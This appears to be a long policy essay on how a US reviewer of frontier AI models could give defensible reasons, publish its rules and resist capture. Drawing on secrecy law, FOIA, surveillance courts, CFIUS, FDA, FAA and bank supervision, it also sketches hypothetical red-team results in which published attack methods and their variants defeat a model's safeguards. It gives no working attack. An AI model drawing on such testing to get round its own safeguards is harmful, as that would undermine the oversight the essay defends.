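Suppose two developers submit Model B and Model C for review. With safeguards switched off, each model takes over a simulated company network in 16 of 40 attempts. The public criterion requires extra safeguards at a success rate of 30%, so both models need them. The reviewer allows the release of Model B on 1 April. On 20 April it limits Model C to customers whose identity the developer has verified, and Model C's developer sues. Assume the Administrative Procedure Act applies and the statute requires officials to consider milder measures.

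The table shows how a court would probably treat each finding if that finding alone supported the part of the decision it concerns.

| What officials wrote about Model C | Would it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Model C poses an unacceptable risk." | No | This is a conclusion without facts, and Model B got the same score |
| "The developer has been hostile in the press." | No | Hostility has nothing to do with the model's risk, and the finding punishes speech |
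| "The developer told us that a filter was running, but its logs show that it was off." | Probably | The finding concerns conduct that affects whether officials can rely on the safeguards |
| "A published method defeated Model C's safeguards in 60 of 200 attempts and Model B's in 2 of 200." | Yes | The models differ in a way that matters, and test records prove it |
| "The method defeated Model C's safeguards in 9 of 200 attempts and Model B's in 5 of 200." | Doubtful | Chance could easily explain the difference |
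| "New evidence shows that our test understated the danger, so we have also reopened our approval of Model B." | Probably | Officials admit the change, explain it and apply it to both models |
| "No milder measure would work." | No | Nothing shows that officials considered one |
| Nothing, but government lawyers later tell the court that Model C is better at chemistry | No | Officials did not rely on this when they decided |

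The row with 9 and 5 successes is the hardest. If both models' safeguards really failed 3.5 percent of the time, a gap of four or more successes would appear in about a third of such comparisons. A deferential judge might not notice this, or might leave the statistics to the testers. But if the developer had made the point in its reply and officials had ignored it, the judge could see, without doing any statistics, that they had left out something important.

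A decision that should survive could be quite short:

> Until 20 May, the developer may supply Model C only to customers whose identity it has verified. Between 8 and 12 April, testers tried the same published method 200 times on each of Models B and C. Model C wrote a working attack 60 times and Model B twice. The developer replied that only an expert could use the method. Five testers without security training then made four attempts each on Model C, and 11 of the 20 succeeded. The developer also offered to block the method. After it did, variants still worked in 41 of 200 attempts, so blocking the method alone is not enough. The restriction will end early if variants succeed in no more than 4 of 1,000 new attempts.

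Officials use the comparison with Model B to explain why two models with the same score received different treatment. They answer the developer's objection with evidence from the trial with untrained testers, and the test of variants shows that they tried a milder measure before rejecting it. Even a judge who doubted that 20 attempts were enough would probably uphold the decision. The developer could still argue that identity checks do not stop an attacker with a real passport, and officials would be wise to add a sentence about that.

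An official can hide a bad motive behind good reasons. One who dislikes a company can order its model tested until a fault turns up, then describe the fault accurately. If testers tried 50 methods on Model C but only the successful one on Model B, nothing in the decision would look wrong. The record should therefore list every method tried on each model, including those that failed, and the reviewer should run the same methods on both models.

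## Deciding what the public and Congress are told

Written reasons let a developer and a judge check a decision, but officials could still tell the public nothing. Outsiders would then have no way to know whether the review catches dangerous models or whether it treats companies alike.

Officials have good reason to withhold some of their tests, as well as trade secrets and working attacks. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed hacking benchmarks could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. An intelligence source may need protection for decades. A release date or a refusal needs to stay secret only until it is announced, but early news of it can move share prices and let a competitor time its own launch to match.

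These are all facts about particular models, people or companies. The need to protect them gives officials much less reason to hide the rules, such as who must submit a model, what the submission must show, who decides and under what law.

### Secret facts and secret law

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued against secret rules in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016). Governments have always hidden facts, such as the names of informants, and a democracy can tolerate that. Rules are different because they determine what officials may do to people. Goitein therefore counts as law any rule or legal interpretation that binds officials, whatever its title. One example is the Justice Department's secret advice on interrogating suspected terrorists after 2001. The best-known memorandum remained in effect for almost two years, and the department withdrew it within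 weeks of a leak to newspapers in 2004.

People can't plan around a secret law, and voters can't ask to change it. Secret law is also likely to be worse, because officials who interpret their own powers in private hear from few people who disagree. Goitein accepts that some rules may have to stay secret, but only if publishing them would very probably lead directly to death, serious injury or major economic damage. Even then, officials would have to share them with the other branches of government.

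Facts and rules are sometimes hard to separate. If the threshold for a covered frontier model mentioned one make of power station controller, publishing it would reveal to attackers that the controller was vulnerable. Officials could keep the make secret and describe the threshold publicly as the ability to disable industrial equipment without human help. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that outsiders cannot see any of the American threshold, whereas the EU's AI Office demands access to models under powers set out in a published law.

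### A surveillance court that began to publish

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve spying on suspected foreign agents in the United States. Its judges normally heard only the government's side and rarely published an opinion. In 2006 the court let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk, under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. It first explained that reading of the law in an opinion in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden leaked one of its orders. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard lawyers on both sides and held that the law did not allow the programme.

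Congress ended the bulk collection that June and changed the court's procedure. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, the judges must now appoint an outside expert to give them another view, unless they find that inappropriate. The director of national intelligence must review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as possible. If the opinion has to stay secret, the government must publish an unclassified summary of the interpretation. A model review should require such summaries too, so that the public can read the law without the facts of the case.

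The reforms had some effect. In 2018 the court heard outside experts and found that the FBI's rules for searching messages collected without a warrant were unlawful. The government published the ruling a year later, and the FBI began recording its reasons for such searches. Another opinion, published in 2023, revealed more than 278,000 improper searches. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, but a proposal to require warrants failed in the House on a tied vote.

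Both opinions came out about a year after the court issued them, a delay that would be too long for a frontier model. Publishing legal rulings also does little to expose factual errors in secret files. The court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and could do so because the office had access to the files.

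### Confidential takeovers and undisclosed flaws

CFIUS keeps nearly everything about individual cases confidential. The law forbids it to disclose what companies file, except in court cases and to Congress and some allied governments, though companies may disclose their own filings. CFIUS also doesn't name most companies when it publishes penalties; T-Mobile is the main exception. But it must report to Congress every year and publish an unclassified version. Outsiders have learned from these reports how often companies withdraw and refile, and that a typical review takes all the time allowed, but they still can't tell whether two similar buyers got similar terms.

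A third system covers software flaws that the government discovers before the software's maker does. Officials must decide whether to tell the maker, so that it can fix the flaw, or keep the flaw secret, so that intelligence agencies can exploit it. The policy for these decisions was secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained a redacted copy. In 2017 the White House published a charter for the system, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The charter names the agencies on the review board, sets their deadlines for responding, and lists the factors they weigh, including how widely people use the product and how valuable the flaw is to intelligence agencies.

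The process deals with matters at least as sensitive as a model review, and there is no public sign that its charter has helped an attacker. Its reporting is much weaker. A 2019 law requires the government to tell Congress each year, in unclassified form, how many flaws it disclosed. The first count to become public was 39 disclosures in 2023. It did not include the number of flaws kept secret, so readers cannot tell whether the government disclosed 39 out of 40, which would suggest a strong preference for disclosure, or 39 out of 400, which would suggest the opposite. A model reviewer that published only its refusals, or only its approvals, would leave the same gap.

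### What officials refused to release in 2026

The American framework of August 2026 corresponds to that charter, but only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

On 3 August, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators asked what standard and legal authority officials would use to restrict a model, and how officials recorded the changes they asked developers to make (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They argued that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. In October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators were asking how far industry had influenced the framework's text.

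Twenty-eight organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, signed the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) in September. They accepted that officials might withhold some passages but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would hurt smaller and open-source laboratories. According to Fortune (2026), a White House official had said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that commented on the draft. Those talks would reduce the disadvantage for the companies included.

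The government has also stopped publishing some model evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop until the executive order is implemented. That month, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Ted Budd, a Republican senator, cited CAISI's published work on the Chinese DeepSeek models as helping businesses choose an AI system.

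Protect Democracy's request under the Freedom of Information Act produced little. In September the White House science office released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing legible except the names of two officials. The refusal of 30 October covered three kinds of record, as Bot Mutiny lists them:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds |
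|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | Classified information, secrecy under another law, privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners could have early access, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 | Classified information, secrecy under another law, confidential business information |

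The government identified the draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority. Goitein's argument is hardest to answer here, because naming the law that supports a review does not help an attacker break into a computer.

### The case for keeping the framework closed

The government's best argument for secrecy is that publishing the 28 messages would help thieves and foreign spies find the trusted partners. A bank or power company with early access to an unreleased hacking model is an obvious target. The framework may also describe how officials guard models during a review and which abilities worry them most. Companies might share less if they expected their suggestions to become public. Officials still learning how to run a review can also correct a private document without having to defend every change.

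These points justify withholding the partners' names and perhaps some passages on security, but they don't explain why officials couldn't release any of the framework's seven pages. The government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them. It could also revise a public document as often as a private one, adding a dated note for each change.

A voluntary framework affects people who never had the choice to decline it, including businesses that wait for a model while their competitors use it. This weakens another argument defenders can make, that the framework isn't law because any developer may decline to take part.

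### How the Freedom of Information Act applies

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, and nine exemptions let the agency refuse. Officials must release any part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. Since 2016, they have generally been allowed to withhold exempt material only if they foresee harm from disclosing it.

The first exemption covers properly classified information. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and may not classify information to restrain competition. Judges usually accept a plausible prediction of harm. In a model review, the exemption would cover an intercepted message about a partner, and probably the details of a working attack on a power station. Officials would find it harder to justify using the exemption to withhold the deadline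 for their decision.

The fourth exemption covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use by holding that an agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. A developer's training methods, customer lists and internal test results would usually qualify if it kept them private and gave them to officials in confidence. The government says the trusted partners came from such customer lists. But a pass mark that officials set is not information obtained from a company, and neither is the result of a test they run, unless that result reveals something the developer supplied.

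The third exemption covers records that another law keeps secret. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies share with officials. That law suits a company's report of an attack much better than a set of rules for reviewing models. The Export Control Reform Act also has a confidentiality clause, and a court rejected one requester's interpretation of it in 2026, according to FOIA Advisor, a website that follows such cases. Basing a review on export law would therefore bring more secrecy.

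The fifth exemption protects privileged advice within the government. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies could not use it to hide the final policies they apply, because Congress wanted to prevent secret law. The White House has a separate privilege for communications with the president and close advisers, and that privilege can also cover finished documents. In the D.C. District Court's *America First Legal Foundation v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023), fourteen agencies claimed it for voter registration plans they had sent to the White House. The framework looks less like advice to the president than those plans do, because officials presented the final version to companies as the terms of a working scheme.

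Even a requester with a good case may wait too long. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) describes the records' value as "measured in weeks". In the quarter covered by its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report*, ONCD received only 13 new requests but had a backlog of 144. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the framework. A statute should therefore require the reviewer to publish certain material without waiting for a request.

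### A publication schedule

| When | What the reviewer publishes | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first review | Legal authority, coverage, criteria, deadlines, possible outcomes and the method of choosing trusted partners | Test questions, and details that would expose a vulnerable product |
| On the day of a decision | The developer, model, outcome, conditions, dates and a page or two of reasons | Working attacks, intelligence sources and trade secrets |
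| 30 days after a repair, or 120 days after the decision if that comes first | Test results, comparisons with other models and an outline of the fault | Details that still work against this model or another one |
| Every January | Numbers of reviews, approvals, conditions, refusals and withdrawals, with the time each took | Figures that would reveal intelligence |
| Every six months, to Congress and an inspector general | A full account of every restriction and request, with a classified annex | The identity of an intelligence source, unless an investigator needs it |

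The third row is based on the disclosure policy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The team gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the fix. In 2025 the team also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected. A model reviewer could likewise announce the outcome at once and explain the attack later.

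Publishing a refusal may reveal a product that the developer has not announced. The reviewer could let the developer delay publication, but for no more than 30 days, because a secret refusal can suit both a company worried about its share price and an official who would rather not explain the decision. The reviewer should publish at a fixed hour after the stock markets close, and its staff should not trade in the shares of AI companies. Announcing a refusal also alerts thieves that the developer holds a dangerous model, so the reviewer should notify the developer a day earlier to give it time to strengthen its security.

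If officials publish only a summary of part of a rule, they should publish the full text of that part after a year unless a senior official renews the withholding in writing.

### Figures that expose unequal treatment

Suppose a reviewer examines 40 models in a year, some from developers that helped officials draft the rules and the rest from other companies.

| | Reviews | Models above the danger threshold | Of those, released only with conditions | Median review |
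|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that helped draft the rules | 24 | 10 | 4 | 20 days |
| Other developers | 16 | 10 | 9 | 29 days |

Overall, officials imposed conditions on 17 percent of the first group's models and 56 percent of the second's. A larger share of the second group's models exceeded the threshold, which explains part of that gap. But among the models above the threshold, officials imposed conditions on 40 percent of the first group's and 90 percent of the second's. If they had treated the groups alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. The figures give an auditor good reason to compare the 20 files, but they don't prove favouritism, because the first group may have had better safeguards.

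The same table could also identify a company. Only one model from the other developers exceeded the threshold without having conditions imposed, and people in the industry could probably guess which. Leaving out the 9 would not prevent this if the report gave the total of 13, because a reader could subtract the first group's 4. The reviewer would have to hide a second figure or merge the groups, but merging them would conceal the unequal treatment.

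CFIUS can publish figures without identifying companies more easily because it received 347 filings in 2025. A reviewer with 40 models from perhaps eight developers can't publish useful figures and also keep the developers anonymous. So it should name the developer at each decision, as the schedule provides, and merge categories only where publishing a number would reveal something secret, such as how many cases involved intelligence about a partner.

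### Oversight by Congress and an inspector general

Some evidence will stay classified, so someone outside the reviewing office has to read it. Before 2013, a few congressional committees knew how the government interpreted the law on phone records, but members could not explain it to voters. In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden could only warn that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out. Classified reports to Congress are therefore a poor substitute for publishing the rules, though they are useful for checking how officials applied them.

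The law should require these reports, because the administration can ignore a letter from senators who lack a majority on a committee. The senior member of each party on the responsible committees should also be able to demand a case file. The Export Control Reform Act already gives the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee a similar right to information collected under that act. Each report should include the testers' disagreements, any warning from a competitor, and any official request to delay a release. If officials have taken a model off the market, the report should reach the committees within a week.

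An inspector general, an auditor within a department who also reports to Congress, can compare many files and interview the people who wrote them. The Commerce Department, the Treasury and the NSA each have one, but the White House does not. That matters because two of its offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and one of them answered the request for the trusted-partner records. Congress could fix this by assigning the decisions to a department that has an inspector general and requiring White House offices to send that department a copy of every request they make to a developer.

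Inspectors general are not a complete safeguard either. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires, and a judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress should also have GAO audit a sample of files every two years, because the president cannot dismiss GAO's head.

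## Keeping the review independent of companies and politicians

Auditors and published figures reveal bias only after officials have made some biased decisions. A statute can also make bias less likely by blocking the ways companies and politicians influence officials.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts about those routes. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics, and nine the control of information. The experts mostly worried that capture would leave AI with weak rules or none. The study collected opinions and did not measure influence on any decision. It also predates the restrictions of 2026, which gave companies much more reason to influence individual reviews.

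### Information and computing power

A reviewer depends on the developer for access to the model, and often for help explaining what the reviewer finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that companies usually invite or pay outside evaluators, and so control the terms. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has reason to soften its criticism. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. That should improve access, but the companies still grant it and can withdraw it.

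Developers also offer safety researchers free computing credits, which creates a similar dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) therefore examines who controls the resources for a test as well as who designs it. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built its own tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. A tester that does this work itself may still need a developer's credits to run the tasks.

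This dependence would show in the hours and access that outsiders get. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a weighted total of testing time:

weighted hours = Σ (hours × independence × access).

Mehta's illustrative access weights run from 0.2 for someone who can only send prompts to 1.0 for someone who has the model's weights. Suppose the developer's own team spends 1,000 hours testing with full access and the reviewer sets its independence at 0.3, so its work counts as 300 hours. An outside institute with an independence of 1 spends 200 hours sending prompts, which counts as 40. Outsiders have then done 17 percent of the raw testing but only 12 percent of the weighted total. With full access, their weighted share would be 40 percent. The access weights are guesses, so the reviewer should publish the raw hours too.

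The best safeguard is to give the reviewer a legal right to access the model and a public budget for computing. The reviewer should also record every request for information that a developer refused or answered late.

### Jobs on the other side

A tester who hopes to work for a developer may avoid annoying it. In a 2016 *BMJ* study, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work for or advise the drug industry. The study does not show whether they had been lenient as reviewers.

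Evidence from other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), who followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that those who later moved to private careers mostly enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill, though there were some signs of leniency where the incentive for it was strongest.

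A model tester could impress a future employer by being lenient or by being strict. An inspector general could check for leniency by comparing how testers treated the companies that later hired them with how they treated other companies, though a small testing office would need several years to produce enough cases.

American law already makes officials step aside from matters affecting a company with which they are negotiating for a job. But it mostly restricts what former officials may ask of the government, and does not stop them from joining the company. A one-year ban on testers working for any developer whose model they reviewed would close that gap. A longer ban would probably deter good applicants, because their skills would go out of date while they waited. Testers who come from a laboratory should also sell their shares in it and stay away from its models for two years.

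### Fees

The law that makes drug companies help pay for FDA reviews expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance targets with the industry. The agency has a reason to accept what the companies want because it needs the next agreement.

Other evidence on the fees companies pay for drug review is more favourable. In 2003 Carpenter and three colleagues attributed faster reviews to having more staff, regardless of who funded the staff. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. These findings support having more reviewers, but they do not show that companies should pay them.

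Fees would be riskier for frontier AI because so few companies would pay them. If five developers each supplied a fifth of the budget, any of them could threaten the reviewer's funding by delaying a release or moving it abroad. If the reviewer relaxed its tests during fee negotiations, that would be a sign that the fees were influencing its work.

Rasser prefers that Congress fund the reviewer, which removes the leverage companies would gain by paying for it but gives politicians more. A reviewer that depends on Congress for money can also end up with a small budget, as CAISI has. Congress could instead set a levy on all large developers by formula, have the Treasury collect it, and guarantee the reviewer a fixed sum for several years. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a similar arrangement, under which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead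 of an annual appropriation.

### Private calls and rivals' complaints

Most of the rules above apply to the people who run the tests, but a company can appeal to more senior officials. The June directive followed a report from a rival company. According to Rasser, the rival's chief executive gave that report to the treasury secretary. Rasser objects to a system that depends on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number".

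One sign of such influence would be a decision that changed after a meeting, without new test results. In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act forbids private communications with the decision-maker about the merits of a case, and requires officials to put any that occur on the public record. Congress could apply a similar rule to model reviews. Anyone in government, including a cabinet secretary, who heard from a company about a pending case would have to send the reviewer a note within two days. The reviewer would add the note to the file and show the developer everything except secrets. Chief executives could still discuss AI policy with cabinet secretaries, but the rule should cover any conversation that mentions a model under review, because some executives would surely describe a complaint as policy.

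Complaints from rival companies need different treatment because the reviewer wants to receive them, but companies could use them to delay each other. One sign of this would be a company whose complaints often led to a hold but seldom to a confirmed fault. The reviewer should require a signed account of the method and results, since knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime. It should also try the same method on the complainant's models. A company reporting a real weakness would lose little from this test, but one trying to single out a competitor would risk exposing the same weakness in its own models.

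### Political leaders, and the example of China

A political leader can threaten the company or the reviewer. A federal judge has found that officials retaliated against Anthropic in the dispute over military contracts. The Center for American Progress describes a subtler possibility, in which a president blocks one company's model but approves a model from a competitor that the president's family has invested in. Warning signs would include a refusal to approve a model soon after a public quarrel, the sudden departure of a senior tester, and questions about a model's opinions.

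China has made such questions part of the review. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The services must uphold "core socialist values". A technical standard of February 2024 turned this into a test:

- the developer compiles at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords;
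- at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable;
- the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse;
- it may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer.

The standard lists 31 risks. The first are political offences such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unfair competition. The standard also limits refusals. This is sensible in itself, because it stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything, but here it also makes the censorship less obvious to users.

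The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, publishes a list of the services that pass. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The pass marks are precise, but they had not made the decision predictable. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that an employee of one company said its model had at first failed for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and took months to pass.

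China's rules required socialist values from the start, so they are weak evidence for Loesel's claim that any approval system will drift towards political control. Chinese companies also cannot rely on courts to strike down such a condition, whereas an American developer could challenge one under the First Amendment, though it might be afraid to sue. The Chinese example is still a good reason to forbid by statute any test of political opinions, and to let a developer report a request for one directly to an inspector general.

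### Rasser's agency

Rasser proposes a permanent agency with several protections against capture. The table adds the main weakness of each.

| Safeguard | Influence it limits | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms for leaders | A new president replacing them all at once | The president can now dismiss them |
| Mandatory unclassified findings | Private deals | Officials can write vague findings |
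| Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules | Hopes of a job | Strict rules shrink the pool of experts |
| Several competing accredited evaluators | Reliance on one laboratory's judgment | Developers may choose the most lenient |
| Public funding instead of fees | Companies' control of the budget | Politicians can cut it |
| GAO audits, and expiry unless Congress renews the agency | An agency that outlives its purpose | Companies can bargain over each renewal |

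Critics say such an agency would be a means of capture disguised as oversight. Rasser replies that the informal system is already captured, since a competitor's private report could set off the June shutdown without anyone independently validating it.

This shows that the system was easy to capture. But a single episode does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, and the government says it made its own assessment. Rasser also goes too far in claiming that a statutory agency's risk of capture is "strictly less". An informal system may handle each case worse but intervene in only a few, while an agency that reviewed 40 models a year would give companies and politicians 40 decisions to influence.

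### What the Supreme Court did to fixed terms

Rasser's article appeared 24 days after a ruling that greatly weakened its first safeguard. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. By law he could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued.

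Six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts had at first applied that decision broadly to boards with several members.

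An agency that makes rules for AI models, blocks releases and imposes fines would clearly exercise executive power. Congress can still give its leaders fixed terms, but the president could dismiss them early. The terms would do little more than draw attention to the dismissal.

The Court did not decide whether the Federal Reserve is different. In a separate case, it ruled narrowly that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A reviewer of AI models could not claim a history like the central bank's.

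The Court also accepted that a body with no executive power might fall outside the rule. Congress could therefore try to protect the head of an institute that only tests models and reports the results, and leave restrictions to an official whom the president can dismiss. The head's protection would become less secure as the institute's findings gained legal weight. If the law forbade any restriction without the institute's agreement, for example, a court might conclude that the institute was exercising executive power.

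The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends are another possibility, since the president doesn't appoint their staff. An agency can still end a centre's contract, so the statute should fix the contract's length and require the agency to publish its reasons for ending it early.

*Slaughter* changes who can keep an agency job, but Congress can still set the job's duties. Those duties now matter more than the length of anyone's term, because a new agency head would still have to find the facts the statute requires, give reasons and defend them in court.

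### Would a permanent agency protect the incumbents?

Suppose a review costs each developer $5 million in staff time and legal advice. That is 0.5 percent of a $1 billion development budget, but 25 percent of a $20 million one. A large laboratory might welcome the cost if it kept smaller rivals out.

Europe's privacy law gives some evidence of this effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites after the law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. The overall changes faded by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

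Rasser unintentionally strengthens the objection by arguing that American certification could become a "market asset" abroad. Companies that hold a valuable certificate have a reason to keep it hard to get and to support the agency whenever its renewal comes up, which makes the expiry date a weaker protection than it looks.

The objection is weaker at the frontier. A company that can afford to train one of the most capable models can afford a review, and the price of computing keeps out far more newcomers than a $5 million expense would. The objection is stronger for developers of open models and companies that adapt existing ones, so the government should pay for the tests, exempt models that fall below both the spending and capability thresholds, and require GAO to report before each renewal on how newcomers fared. If the agency mostly delayed small companies and found few dangers, Congress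 should let it expire.

### When the company checks itself

US aviation law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the testing in its reviews to an aircraft maker's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

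The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 and 2021 that the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system, then made it more powerful during flight tests. FAA engineers did not fully understand it until after the first crash. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report included a 2016 survey by Boeing in which 39 percent of the representatives who answered had felt undue pressure and about 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

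In another inquiry, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary viewed delegation more favorably, concluding in January 2020 that the system was effective and warning against radical changes. The committee could cite decades of improving safety under that system. The FAA also had little choice but to delegate, since just over 40 of its officials oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did delegated work.

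A model reviewer with a small staff would face the same temptation to delegate more tests as deadlines approached. It could let developers run routine tests, but it should run any test of a new ability or a changed safeguard itself. The law Congress passed in late 2020 also requires the FAA to approve each representative individually and forbids companies to stop representatives from talking to FAA staff.

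### Private evaluators or resident examiners

Congress is considering both private and government evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals that appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release and, like the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside the companies, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

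Private evaluators can pay well and hire quickly, but they need clients, which can bias their findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a field experiment with the regulator to change this for a random subset of 473 factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. These auditors became about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered most.

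The FRONTIER Act falls short of the Gujarat model. The wording of *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, suggests that each developer would choose its own verifier. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains that the July version would have GAO report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry. These reports would help Congress notice a problem but would not remove its cause, so assigning verifiers from a pool would be better.

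Almost no assessors are available, either. The Institute for Security and Technology raised this objection in June to OpenAI's proposed federal framework, which relies on certified assessors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Developers will therefore choose auditors before Congress has decided how to license them.

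*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short political proposal published in November 2026 with no named author, takes the other approach. It would place a team of federal examiners inside each company that develops the most advanced models, as is done at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to the company's facilities and to its models while they were still being built. The proposal limits their work to national security and excludes content moderation and business decisions.

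Government examiners have no clients to please, and by watching development they could notice problems they would miss if they tested only the finished model. But examiners who work inside a company for years may come to share its views. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks where they worked. The November framework sets no limit on how long an examiner can stay with one company. Nuclear inspectors have normally had to move after seven years. That would be far too long in AI, where two years seems more reasonable.

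Research on banks also supports bringing in a second team. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often. Much of the difference probably came from state officials' concern for local business, so rotating people within one agency might achieve less than alternating between agencies.

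ARI (2026), a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes starting with government examiners and adding private verifiers only once a market exists that can resist capture. In its scenario about a fictional developer, the resident team is separate from the testers. The developer gives notice 45 days before it starts using a new model internally, and specialists from a national laboratory then come to test it. Each specialist covers one kind of risk at every company.

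| | Private evaluators | Resident government examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Several can repeat the same test | They see development as it happens |
| How a company could influence them | The promise of more work | Familiarity, and later jobs |
| How a politician could influence them | A threat to their licence | Dismissal or transfer |
| Most useful protection | The reviewer assigns and pays them | Rotation, and a separate team for tests |

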